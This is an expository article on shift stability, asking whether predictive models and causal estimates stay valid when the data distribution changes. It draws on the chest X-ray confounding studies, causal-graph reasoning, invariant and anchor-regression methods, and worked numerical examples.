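# Shift stability: whether causal and predictive models hold when the data distribution changes

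## Why a relationship in one dataset can fail in another

A statistical relationship, predictive model or estimated effect has shift stability if it still holds when the data come from another place, time or population. The question comes up in medicine, economics and machine learning, wherever people fit a model to data from one setting and rely on it in another. "Stable" here means the same across settings, whereas in engineering it means that a system settles after a disturbance.

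A well-known failure involves models that read chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on parts of a collection of 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They scored each neural network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. The one trained at NIH scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained on both hospitals together scored 0.931 on new patients from those two and 0.815 in Indiana. The two trained at a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, but Indiana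 had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

The 0.931 deserves a closer look. Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label 34.2% of the time and NIH's 1.2% of the time. A rule that ignored the picture entirely and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. On each hospital's patients separately, the pooled network managed only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. So a good part of its apparent skill was telling the hospitals apart, which is worthless in Indiana. (It still had the best Indiana score of the three networks. Pooling did no visible harm there, but the home score promised far too much.)

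Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on test data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on data from those hospitals and 0.641 on data from Indiana. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap, so the drop in Indiana is less certain than the inflated score at the training hospitals.

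The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. A network told the two departments apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues concluded only that such differences "may confound predictions". Later accounts make stronger claims. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms*, describe the model as having learned links between pneumonia and the text, orientation and colouring of the image. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates shows that the networks used the hospital as a clue, but the evidence on any particular feature of style shows only that a network can detect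 it, not that it used the feature to predict pneumonia.

Such shortcuts also have sources other than style. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model of three-year mortality in which, for 68% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more informative than the result. Ordering times depend on hospital policy and doctors' habits. *RoentMod* (2026) presents a tool for adding a chosen disease to a real X-ray. It reports that general-purpose chest X-ray models use one visible disease as a clue to another, and that training on the edited images removed this shortcut.

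How much accuracy a chest X-ray model loses at another hospital is still unsettled. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public datasets and found mostly large drops. Their best NIH-trained network fell from 0.921 on NIH images to 0.516 on Stanford images, which is close to guessing. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a similar network on images from the same two institutions. Its score fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, and it did better on images from Hanoi than on those from NIH. The studies cover different diseases and use different labels. Chapagai and colleagues tested on Stanford labels agreed by several radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted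 from reports. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and some of the larger drop could come from image processing or the training setup.

However, the network's decisions got worse even where its ranking remained good. Chapagai and colleagues used NIH data to set the score above which the network reports a disease. When they applied that threshold at Stanford, the share of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases that the network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its ranking score for edema stayed above 0.82.

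### Environments and types of shift

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a year, a country or an experiment. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later applied to. The usual types of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the outcome $Y$ changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
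|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of the inputs | The outcome's distribution given the inputs | Patients at the new hospital are older, but age and test results imply the same risk as before |
| Label shift | How frequent the outcome is | The inputs' distribution given the outcome | Cancer is more common at the new clinic, but tumours look the same on a scan |
| Conditional shift | The outcome's distribution given the inputs | Nothing in particular | One hospital labels "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and another does not |

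Label shift can be extreme. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, 27 of 103 from Emory, and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. If a hypothetical sign appeared on 80% of malignant masses and 20% of benign ones in every dataset, then by Bayes' rule a mass with that sign would be malignant with probability 0.77 in the Duke set, 0.59 in the Emory set and over 0.99 in the iCAD set. $P(Y \mid X)$ would differ because the proportion of malignant cases differs, even though $P(X \mid Y)$ is the same in all three.

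Strictly speaking, label shift is also a conditional shift. It has its own name because it is simple to correct. Anyone who knows the label frequencies in the new data can put them into Bayes' rule and keep the rest of the model. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests an epidemiological study as one source for these frequencies. When two hospitals label by different rules, this correction doesn't work, and someone may have to relabel the images.

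Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, because the model only estimates $P(Y \mid X)$. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that fitting to finite data favours simple functions that work well where the training inputs were dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

Real cases combine more than one type of shift. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai partly because most of its patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labelling software recorded pneumonia whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility in a report.

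### Causal graphs and open paths

Sorting out such a mixture requires a description of how the data arose, such as a causal graph. The points in the graph are variables, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second, and no path along the arrows returns to its start. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that generates it from its direct causes and random noise. The mechanism of a variable $V$ can be written as the probability $P(V \mid \text{direct causes of } V)$, and the product of all the mechanisms is the joint distribution of the data. If two variables share a cause that nobody recorded, many authors draw this unobserved common cause as a two-headed arrow between them.

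An intervention is a change imposed on a mechanism from outside. In a randomised trial, a coin toss replaces the doctor's judgement in choosing the treatment, which removes every arrow into "treatment" in the causal graph and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A milder intervention alters a mechanism without replacing it. It need not be intended as an experiment; a hospital intervenes in this way when it buys new scanners.

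Two variables can be associated without either causing the other. To see when, follow the paths between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Castro and colleagues explain the cases with sunlight and skin cancer:

- In a chain, sunlight damages skin cells and the damage leads to cancer. Sunlight therefore predicts cancer, until the analyst conditions on the damage, that is, compares only people with the same amount of it. After that, sunlight adds nothing.
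- With a common cause, sunlight both damages skin and raises vitamin D. Vitamin D then predicts skin damage, although taking supplements would not cause any. Among people with equal sun exposure the association disappears.
- With a common effect, sunlight and genetic predisposition both contribute to skin damage and are unrelated in the population at large. Among people who have skin damage, those who avoided the sun are more likely to have the predisposition, because something must have caused the damage.

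Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or on a common cause closes the path at that variable, while conditioning on a common effect, or on anything downstream of it, opens the path at the common effect. A longer path carries information only if it is open at every step.

In the graph that Subbaswamy and colleagues draw for the X-ray case, the hospital department $W$ influences whether the patient has pneumonia, $Y$, because sicker people lie on the wards. It also influences the image style $S$, because departments own different machines. Disease and style both shape the X-ray itself, $Z$. The department is missing from the data, so the path from style back to department and on to pneumonia is open, and style becomes a clue to disease. The mechanisms multiply to

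$$P(W)\,P(Y \mid W)\,P(S \mid W)\,P(Z \mid Y, S),$$

and a classifier that sees the X-ray and its style is estimating

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) \;\propto\; P(Z \mid Y, S)\sum_{W} P(W)\,P(Y \mid W)\,P(S \mid W).$$

Suppose Mount Sinai's two departments exchange scanners. Only $P(S \mid W)$ changes, but the sum includes it, so the classifier's target changes too. The pneumonia rate among images with inverted colours rises from 32.8% to 41.1%, while the model still treats inverted colours as a sign of lower risk. If the department were an input, the sum would vanish and $P(S \mid W)$ would cancel, since it does not depend on $Y$. This would leave $P(Z \mid Y, S)\,P(Y \mid W)$, which does not depend on how scanners are assigned to departments.

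### Why causal relationships are candidates for stability

The scanner example assumed that switching scanners does not change the other mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) calls the general form of this assumption the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, intervening on one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

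Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude $A$ and temperature $T$ differs between the two countries. If we factor it in the causal direction, into $P(A)$ and $P(T \mid A)$, the second factor is nearly the same in both countries because it describes how altitude produces temperature. If we instead factor it into $P(T)$ and $P(A \mid T)$, both factors differ between the countries. The idea that causal mechanisms stay stable when other parts of a system change is older than machine learning. The economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a causal system leaves the rest intact, and Herbert Simon is credited with the criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

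This is why it makes sense to look for stability in causal relationships. If the mechanism that produces the outcome doesn't change, a model that predicts the outcome from its direct causes stays correct no matter how much the distributions of those causes, or of other variables in the graph, change. An association that runs through a common cause depends on several mechanisms, and a change in any of them can break it.

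An outcome's causes are only candidates for stable predictors. The outcome's own mechanism may change, as when a new treatment alters who survives. An unobserved common cause of the outcome and its causes recreates the problem in the X-ray example. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small shifts usually affect only a few mechanisms.

The principle is more believable for some mechanisms than for others. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) defend it for natural mechanisms, such as the way cells splice genetic messages, which may work similarly in species with quite different genomes. Castro and colleagues extend it to a radiologist's decision to refer a patient for further tests, because guidelines fix the rule regardless of which scans arrive. This extension is less convincing, because a clinic that suddenly receives twice as many suspicious scans may run short of biopsy appointments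 and raise its threshold for referral, which would make the mechanism depend on its input.

Diagnosis has a further difficulty because it predicts a cause from its effect. Disease causes the image, so the mechanism is $P(\text{image} \mid \text{disease})$, but the model has to supply $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{image})$, which changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common. The 2012 paper calls this anticausal prediction and recommends modelling the mechanism first, then using Bayes' rule to get $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{image})$. Predicting an effect from its cause avoids the problem, since a change in how often the causes occur is only covariate shift, which leaves $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$ unchanged.

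The causal direction between image and label is not always obvious. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would have changed a dermatologist's diagnosis made by eye, but not a biopsy result. Labels taken from radiology reports, like those in the pneumonia study, fall somewhere in between because the radiologist read the image but may also have seen the blood tests.

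### Adapting to a known target or preparing for unseen ones

A developer's options for handling a shift depend on whether data from the new environment exist yet. Subbaswamy and colleagues call a method reactive if it uses data from a known target, labelled or not, to adjust the model. Under covariate shift, for instance, the developer can weight each training image by how common such images are at the new hospital divided by how common they were at the old one. This requires images from the new hospital, and it cannot make up for kinds of patient missing from the training data. A reactive method also seems suited to the failed thresholds at Stanford, since the ranking was mostly intact and a set of local labelled cases might be enough to reset them.

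A proactive method has to work without any target data. A company that will sell its model to hospitals it has no data from, or that expects its customers to replace their scanners next year, must decide in advance which relationships to distrust and train a model that does not rely on them. It can ask experts to name the mechanisms likely to change, or collect data from many environments and keep the relationships that hold in all of them. Collecting data needs less expertise, but its guarantees cover only hospitals that resemble a mixture of those in the collection. Asking experts depends on someone anticipating the right shift, which is hard. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they went through the images by hand.

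## Stating what is supposed to be stable, and under which shifts

A claim that a model is stable can be tested only if it specifies what should stay the same, under which shifts, and how much change still counts as stable (the tolerance). A developer who calls a pneumonia model stable might mean that its AUC stays above 0.75 at hospitals with other scanners, or that its probabilities stay correct when the patients are older, and a model can do one without the other.

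The set of shifts usually includes some that the data don't cover. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, separates the observed environments, such as ten countries, from the larger set where the model has to work, such as all countries. Statistical tests cover only the ten. Often there is also no sensible probability distribution over the larger set. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) describes an environment as "an index chosen by the experimenter, not a random draw". Without such a distribution, definitions of stability tend to require that something hold in every environment in the set, rather than in, say, 95% of them.

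### A worked example

Three variables are enough to show the problem. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use an example that *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) traces to a 1921 paper by Wright. In a simplified version, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = bY + \varepsilon_2.$$

$X_1$ can represent exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of a disease, and $X_2$ a blood marker that responds to the disease with strength $b$, which depends on the laboratory. $X_1$ and the two noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, $b = 1$.

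$X_1$ then predicts $Y$ with an error of variance 1, and $X_2$ is a second reading of $Y$, also with an error of variance 1. The best predictor that uses both is their average, $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Using $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 for any value of $b$.

At a laboratory with a different $b$, the averaging predictor is off by

$$Y - \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} = \frac{1-b}{2}\,X_1 + \left(1 - \frac{b}{2}\right)\varepsilon_Y - \frac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon_2,$$

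so its mean squared error is

$$\frac{(1-b)^2}{4} + \left(1-\frac{b}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{b^2 - 3b + 3}{2}.$$

At $b = -1$ this is 3.5, seven times the training error, while always predicting 0 would give only 2. The average beats $X_1$ alone when $b^2 - 3b + 1 < 0$, or for $b$ between about 0.38 and 2.62. Some shifts reduce the error below its training value; at $b = 1.5$ it is 0.375.

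The marker is as informative at $b = -1$ as it was in training. The best predictor there is $(X_1 - X_2)/2$, again with an error of 0.5, so the shift is a problem only for a developer who has to choose the model before the shift.

### What can stay the same

Subbaswamy and colleagues apply the word "stable" to a distribution. They start from a causal graph in which someone has marked the unstable edges, the arrows whose relationship may differ between environments. For some chosen information $Z$, Subbaswamy and colleagues define $P(Y \mid Z)$ as stable if

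$$P_{E_1}(Y \mid Z) = P_{E_2}(Y \mid Z)$$

for any two environments $E_1$ and $E_2$ that share the graph and differ only in the mechanisms behind the marked arrows. In the blood-marker example the unstable edge runs from $Y$ to $X_2$. $P(Y \mid X_1)$ is normal with mean $X_1$ and variance 1 at every $b$, so it is stable. $P(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$ has mean $(X_1 + bX_2)/(1+b^2)$, so it is not. $P(Y)$ is stable too, but it supports nothing better than always predicting 0.

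Requiring the whole distribution to stay the same is strict, and a stable mean is sometimes enough. In the original version by Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. $P(Y \mid X_1)$ therefore differs between the two, but its mean is $X_1$ in both. The best prediction from $X_1$ stays the same, although its mean squared error doubles.

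For an estimated effect, the object is a parameter, which may have to keep its sign or stay within a range. If an analyst regresses $Y$ on both variables, the coefficient on $X_1$ is $1/(1+b^2)$. It drops from 0.5 at $b = 1$ to 0.2 at $b = 2$, even though the causal effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ is 1 throughout. The sign is stable here and the size is not. The coefficient on $X_2$, $b/(1+b^2)$, doesn't even keep its sign. (The s-value grades this kind of fragility by how small a shift could bring a parameter to zero.)

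A hospital buying a model will probably care most about risk, the expected loss. The stability claim would then be that the risk stays below some bound $r$ in every environment in the set, or equivalently that the worst-case risk does. Requiring the same risk in every environment is a different condition, and not always a sensible one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes training models to have similar risks across environments, but notes that when some cases are noisier than others, this can force the model to predict equally badly everywhere.

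The last object is the individual prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a model that predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the model depends on sentiment, which the analyst may regard as irrelevant. Write $X(a)$ for the input as it would have been if the irrelevant attribute had the value $a$ and nothing else had changed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

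$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a'))$$

for all values $a$ and $a'$, except perhaps on inputs of probability zero. In the marker example, take a patient with $X_1 = 1$, $Y = 2$ and no noise in the marker. If the laboratory had $b = -1$ instead of $b = 1$, the averaging predictor would change from 1.5 to $-0.5$, while the predictor that uses only $X_1$ would stay at 1.

One edit to the attribute that changes a model's prediction refutes counterfactual invariance, but testing more edits can't prove it, because the definition covers every input and ordinary data contain only one version of each. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that must appear in ordinary data if the property holds. When the label causes the text, as a reviewer's star rating does, predictions must be independent of the attribute among reviews with the same rating. When the text causes the label, as with helpfulness votes, and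 an unrecorded common cause links the attribute to the label, predictions must be independent of the attribute across all reviews. These two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer who gets the causal direction wrong will check for the wrong pattern. Finding the right pattern is necessary but doesn't prove invariance, because the pattern describes groups of reviews and the definition applies to each review.

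### How these kinds of stability come apart

A stable $P(Y \mid X)$ does not guarantee a stable error rate. Suppose a test result is either clear or borderline, and that at every clinic the best possible diagnosis is right for 95% of clear results and 60% of borderline ones. The error rate is then 8.5% at a clinic where 10% of results are borderline and 22.5% at one where half are, even though $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same at both. Searching for invariant relationships can't help with this, because the relationship between the full set of inputs and $Y$ is already invariant.

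Stable risk does not require a stable relationship either. Let $X$ be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let $Y = cX$, where $c$ is 1 in one environment and $-1$ in the other. Always predicting 0 has a mean squared error of 2.5 in both environments, although $P(Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ both differ between them. No predictor has a lower worst-case risk, because the average of any predictor $f$'s two risks is $E[X^2] + E[f(X)^2]$, which is at least 2.5. A model can therefore have the same risk in both environments, and the lowest achievable worst-case risk, without having found a relationship that holds in both.

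Veitch and colleagues connect counterfactual invariance to accuracy only for shifts that keep the causal graph and $P(Y)$ fixed and change the non-causal association between the attribute and the label. Even under these shifts, a counterfactually invariant predictor can discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. Length then helps predict helpfulness in every environment, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment may not use it.

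The machine learning literature uses "invariant" for several of these properties. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, count five families of methods with different notions of invariance and observe that these notions often contradict one another. For example, the distribution of the hypothetical sign on breast masses is invariant given the diagnosis, but the sign's overall frequency is not, and a method that forced the frequencies to match would have to discard information about cancer.

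Wang and Veitch argue that the causal structure determines which notion is appropriate. Their main example is a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affect the photographs. The disease causes the image, so they recommend features whose distribution given the diagnosis is the same at every clinic. Under their assumptions, the risk of a model built on such features can change only if the disease becomes more or less common. If the factor disturbing the inputs instead shares a changing common cause with the outcome, and the outcome does not cause the inputs, an invariant representation may provide no guarantee.

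### Choosing the set of shifts

The broadest way to describe a shift is to name a mechanism and let it change arbitrarily. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this a mechanism shift and define two narrower types. A mean shift changes only the intercept of a variable's equation, and an edge-strength shift changes only the influence of one cause. Changing $b$ is an edge-strength shift. A calibration fault that adds a constant $s$ to every marker reading is a mean shift. It raises the error of the averaging predictor to $0.5 + s^2/4$, which exceeds 1 when $|s|$ is greater than about 1.41.

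Subbaswamy and colleagues leave the size of the shifts unbounded because failures in fields like medicine are serious and it is hard to specify accurately how large a shift could be. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, object that real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large, and that protecting against all of them reduces accuracy under ordinary conditions. The example illustrates both points. The table gives mean squared errors, and its second row is the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk for $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

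| Predictor | At $b = 1$ | Worst case for $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5 | At $b = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ | 0.50 | 0.875 | 3.50 |
| $0.8X_1 + 0.4X_2$ | 0.56 | 0.80 | 2.48 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second predictor is better than $X_1$ alone at every $b$ within the assumed bounds, but much worse if $b$ turns out to be $-1$. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. They compare the causal function, which predicts from the outcome's causes alone, with the predictor that has the lowest worst-case risk over the set of shifts the developer planned for. As long as the actual shifts lie within that set, the second predictor does at least as well in the worst case. Outside the set, it can do worse than the causal function.

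The causal function can have the lowest worst-case risk even when the shifts are bounded. At $b = 0$ the marker is pure noise and no predictor can have a risk below 1, so predicting from $X_1$ alone has the lowest worst-case risk over any set of $b$ values that includes 0. Christiansen and colleagues show that a single intervention is enough in their model if it makes the inputs independent of the unobserved influences on the outcome. The developer therefore needs to know only whether the marker could ever stop responding to the disease, not how far $b$ might shift.

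Allowing unbounded shifts in $b$ is also less cautious than it sounds, because it still assumes that every other mechanism stays the same. If $X_1$ stopped affecting $Y$, the error of the predictor considered safe for any $b$ would double from 1 to 2.

A divergence ball involves the opposite assumption. It contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution, so it allows small changes to all mechanisms, including the outcome's own, but no large change to any. A common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the new density to the old one. In the example, changing $b$ moves the distribution by a KL divergence of $(b-1)^2$. So $b = 0$ and $b = 2$ are equally far from training, but the averaging predictor's error is 1.5 at $b = 0$ and 0.5 at $b = 2$. Raising the mean of $X_1$ by 10 produces a divergence of 50 but doesn't harm either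 the averaging predictor or $X_1$ alone. The distance is therefore a poor guide to how much a shift harms a predictor, and whoever picks $\rho$ has to defend a number with no obvious clinical meaning. A KL ball also excludes values that never occur in training, although other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, allow them.

Bounded mean shifts are easier to interpret when the training data come from several places. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call a variable such as the hospital an anchor if it influences the other variables and none of them influences it. They consider shifts in the directions in which the anchor already moves the data, with a squared size of up to $\gamma$ times what the training data show. In their linear model, split each patient's prediction error into the hospital's average error $m$ and the patient's deviation $d$ from it. The worst-case risk over these shifts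 is exactly

$$E[d^2] + \gamma\,E[m^2].$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary training risk, and $\gamma = 4$ covers shifts twice as large as those between the training hospitals. No value of $\gamma$ covers shifts in a direction in which those hospitals never differed, or changes in a slope such as $b$.

Finally, a developer can assume that the new population is a reweighted version of the old one, with more of some patients and fewer of others. If it is a mixture of the training environments, the model's risk is a weighted average of its risks in those environments, so the worst case is the training environment with the highest risk. If it could be any sufficiently large subgroup, the developer has to look for the subsample of that size or larger where the model's risk is highest. Reweighting doesn't cover changes to the measurements themselves, such as those caused by a noisier scanner.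 Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, treat this as a separate kind of shift, data corruption, and cite evidence that models that withstand reweighting can still be vulnerable to corruption.

### Asking how large a shift would have to be

Instead of fixing the size of the shifts and computing the worst risk, one can fix the acceptable risk and look for the smallest shift that exceeds it. Blanchet and colleagues define stability in this way, and their definition contains all three parts of a claim:

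$$\inf_Q \; D(Q, P_{\text{train}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_Q[\text{loss}] \ge r.$$

The risk is what should be stable, $r$ is the tolerance, and the distance $D$ determines which shifts count as small. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) prefers measures of this type because they don't require choosing the size of a ball of distributions in advance. They do require choosing $r$, but a hospital can more easily specify an unacceptable error rate than a KL divergence.

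The answer still depends on which shifts are eligible. For the averaging predictor and $r = 1$, the smallest sufficient change in $b$ is from 1 to 0.38, a KL divergence of 0.38. If every mechanism may change, a divergence of 0.15 is enough, because the shift can also alter the noise in $Y$. The predictor therefore looks more than twice as robust when only $b$ may change. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) defines a similar radius for a scientific conclusion as the size of the smallest perturbation that reverses it, and treats the eligible perturbations and their scale as part of the scientific claim. It also notes that such a radius "says nothing about how likely an adverse perturbation is".

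### Stability of the training algorithm

Statisticians also use "stability" for something that involves no new environment. An algorithm has algorithmic stability if small changes to its training data barely change its output. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, measure this for an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ by

$$E\left[(\mathcal{A}(D) - \mathcal{A}(D'))^2\right],$$

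where $D$ is the original dataset and $D'$ a perturbed copy, for instance with one randomly chosen row deleted. The most common version, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states, is uniform stability: deleting any one of $m$ training examples changes the expected loss by at most $\beta(m)$, a bound that shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

Algorithmic stability matters for accuracy on new data from the same source. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that replacing one training example with a fresh draw from the same distribution changes the loss, on average, by the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data. The new data in that result come from the training distribution, and *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) likewise defines stability for independent draws from a single distribution.

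The two kinds of stability are independent. The averaging predictor, fit to a million patients with $b = 1$, hardly changes when one patient is deleted, but its error at $b = -1$ is still about 3.5. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ fit to five patients may change a lot when one is deleted, even though the relationship it estimates is the same at every laboratory.

Stability under resampling has the same limitation. An analyst may refit a model on many random subsets of the data and trust the variables that keep appearing, or average the fitted models (bagging). Barber and Samworth report that bagging guarantees stability to deleted data for any base algorithm with a bounded output. In the example, though, nearly every large random subset of the training data would give $X_2$ a weight near 0.5, because $b = 1$ throughout the training data.

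Random splitting can hide a shift that the data contain. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. A split by writer would have shown how well a model classifies digits in unfamiliar handwriting. For choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, Bühlmann similarly suggests leaving out whole environments instead of random rows and judging the model by its worst error on the environments left out.

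## Building a stable predictor when the causal graph is known

A developer with data from a single hospital can't observe which relationships vary between hospitals. That knowledge has to come from people who understand how the data arose. Subbaswamy and colleagues show how to use it once someone has written it down as a causal graph:

1. Draw the graph, including any unobserved common causes.
2. Mark the unstable edges. If a variable's whole mechanism may change, mark every arrow into it.
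3. Check whether an open path connects the model's inputs to the outcome through an unstable edge.
4. If one does, remove that edge's influence on the prediction.
5. Fit a model to what remains. Any type of model will do.

Steps 1 and 2 come before fitting a model. For example, *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) specifies the graph and the allowed changes before building prediction intervals. It allows changes in the distribution of patients' contexts and in the outcome's distribution within each context, but assumes that a proxy measurement's distribution given context and outcome stays the same.

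### Checking for an unstable path

Step 3 relies on Theorem 1 of Subbaswamy and colleagues, under which $P(Y \mid \text{inputs})$ is stable if the mechanism that generates $Y$ is stable and no open path from the inputs to $Y$ contains an unstable edge. The X-ray classifier fails this test because the open path from image style through department to pneumonia contains the unstable edge from department to style.

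Taken literally, the theorem's condition can hold even when the distribution is unstable. Suppose age influences a disease, the new hospital's patients are older, and the model has no inputs. No path starts at an input, and $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{age})$ is stable, so the condition holds, but $P(\text{disease})$ changes. The proof relies on a stricter check, which is the one to use. This check adds an extra node for each mechanism that may change, with an arrow into the variable that the mechanism generates. The distribution is stable if, given the inputs, no open path leads from an extra node to $Y$. In the example, the path from the extra node through age to disease is open, and making age an input closes it.

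Leaving a variable out as a precaution can make a predictor unstable. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) proves this for a variable $V$ that influences both the disease $Y$ and the measurements $X$. When only the distribution of $V$ changes, $P(Y \mid X, V)$ stays the same, but in general $P(Y \mid X)$ does not.

### Three ways to remove an unstable edge

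Subbaswamy and colleagues compare three ways to carry out step 4 on a graph with four variables. For example, let $Y$ be a disease, $V$ the patient's age, $X$ the dose of a drug and $Z$ blood pressure. Age influences the disease, the disease influences the dose, and both disease and dose influence blood pressure. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of disease and makes doctors more likely to prescribe the drug, so a two-headed arrow also joins $X$ and $Y$. The unstable edge is $Y \to X$, because hospitals treat the disease differently.

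The simplest option is to condition on fewer variables. The developer has to drop the dose because the unstable edge points to it, and blood pressure because it depends on the dose. This leaves $P(Y \mid V)$, which the developer can always estimate by fitting an ordinary model to the training data. But this predictor doesn't use the direct effect of the disease on blood pressure, even though that effect is stable.

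Another option is to intervene, which means treating the dose as if someone had set it from outside to the value that the patient actually received. This is written $do(X)$. It deletes every arrow into $X$, so the mechanism of $X$ drops out of the product:

$$P(Y \mid V, Z, do(X)) \;\propto\; P(Y \mid V)\,P(Z \mid X, Y).$$

The model can now use blood pressure, interpreted relative to the dose. It still loses the information from smoking, because an intervention on $X$ deletes every arrow into $X$. Interventional distributions are also not always identifiable, that is, computable from the training distribution. When variables share unrecorded causes, two causal models can imply the same training distribution but different effects of an intervention.

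The most precise option uses a counterfactual value, $X(Y=0)$, the dose that this patient would have received without the disease. It removes only $Y \to X$ and keeps the path through smoking, but the developer needs the equations as well as the graph. If the dose is $aY$ plus other influences, then $X(Y=0) = X - aY$. Computing this requires $Y$, which the model is supposed to predict. The example therefore shows which information a counterfactual would preserve, but not how to use it on a new patient.

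Any stable distribution that conditioning can produce can also be written as an interventional distribution, and any stable interventional distribution can be written as a counterfactual one. So if no stable counterfactual distribution exists, no stable distribution of any kind does. Subbaswamy and colleagues leave open the problem of designing an algorithm that always finds a stable counterfactual distribution when one exists.

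A simulation by Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, shows how much intervening can recover. It uses nearly the same graph, except that the disease no longer affects the dose directly, and the unstable edge runs from the unrecorded cause $U$ to the dose:

$$Y = 0.5V + 5U + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = \alpha U + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Z = 0.2Y - X + \varepsilon_Z.$$

$V$, $U$ and the noise terms are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.1, and $\alpha$ varies between environments. Adding the dose back to the blood pressure gives $Z + X = 0.2Y + \varepsilon_Z$, which does not involve $\alpha$. At every $\alpha$, the equations imply a mean squared error of 0.26 for the best prediction from $V$ alone and 0.127 for the interventional predictor, which uses $V$ and $Z + X$. An ordinary regression on all three inputs, fit to equal amounts of data from $\alpha = 4$ and $\alpha = 8$, has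 a training error of 0.035. Its error is lower than the interventional predictor's for $\alpha$ between about 1.5 and 12.1, but at $\alpha = -5$ it is 0.57.

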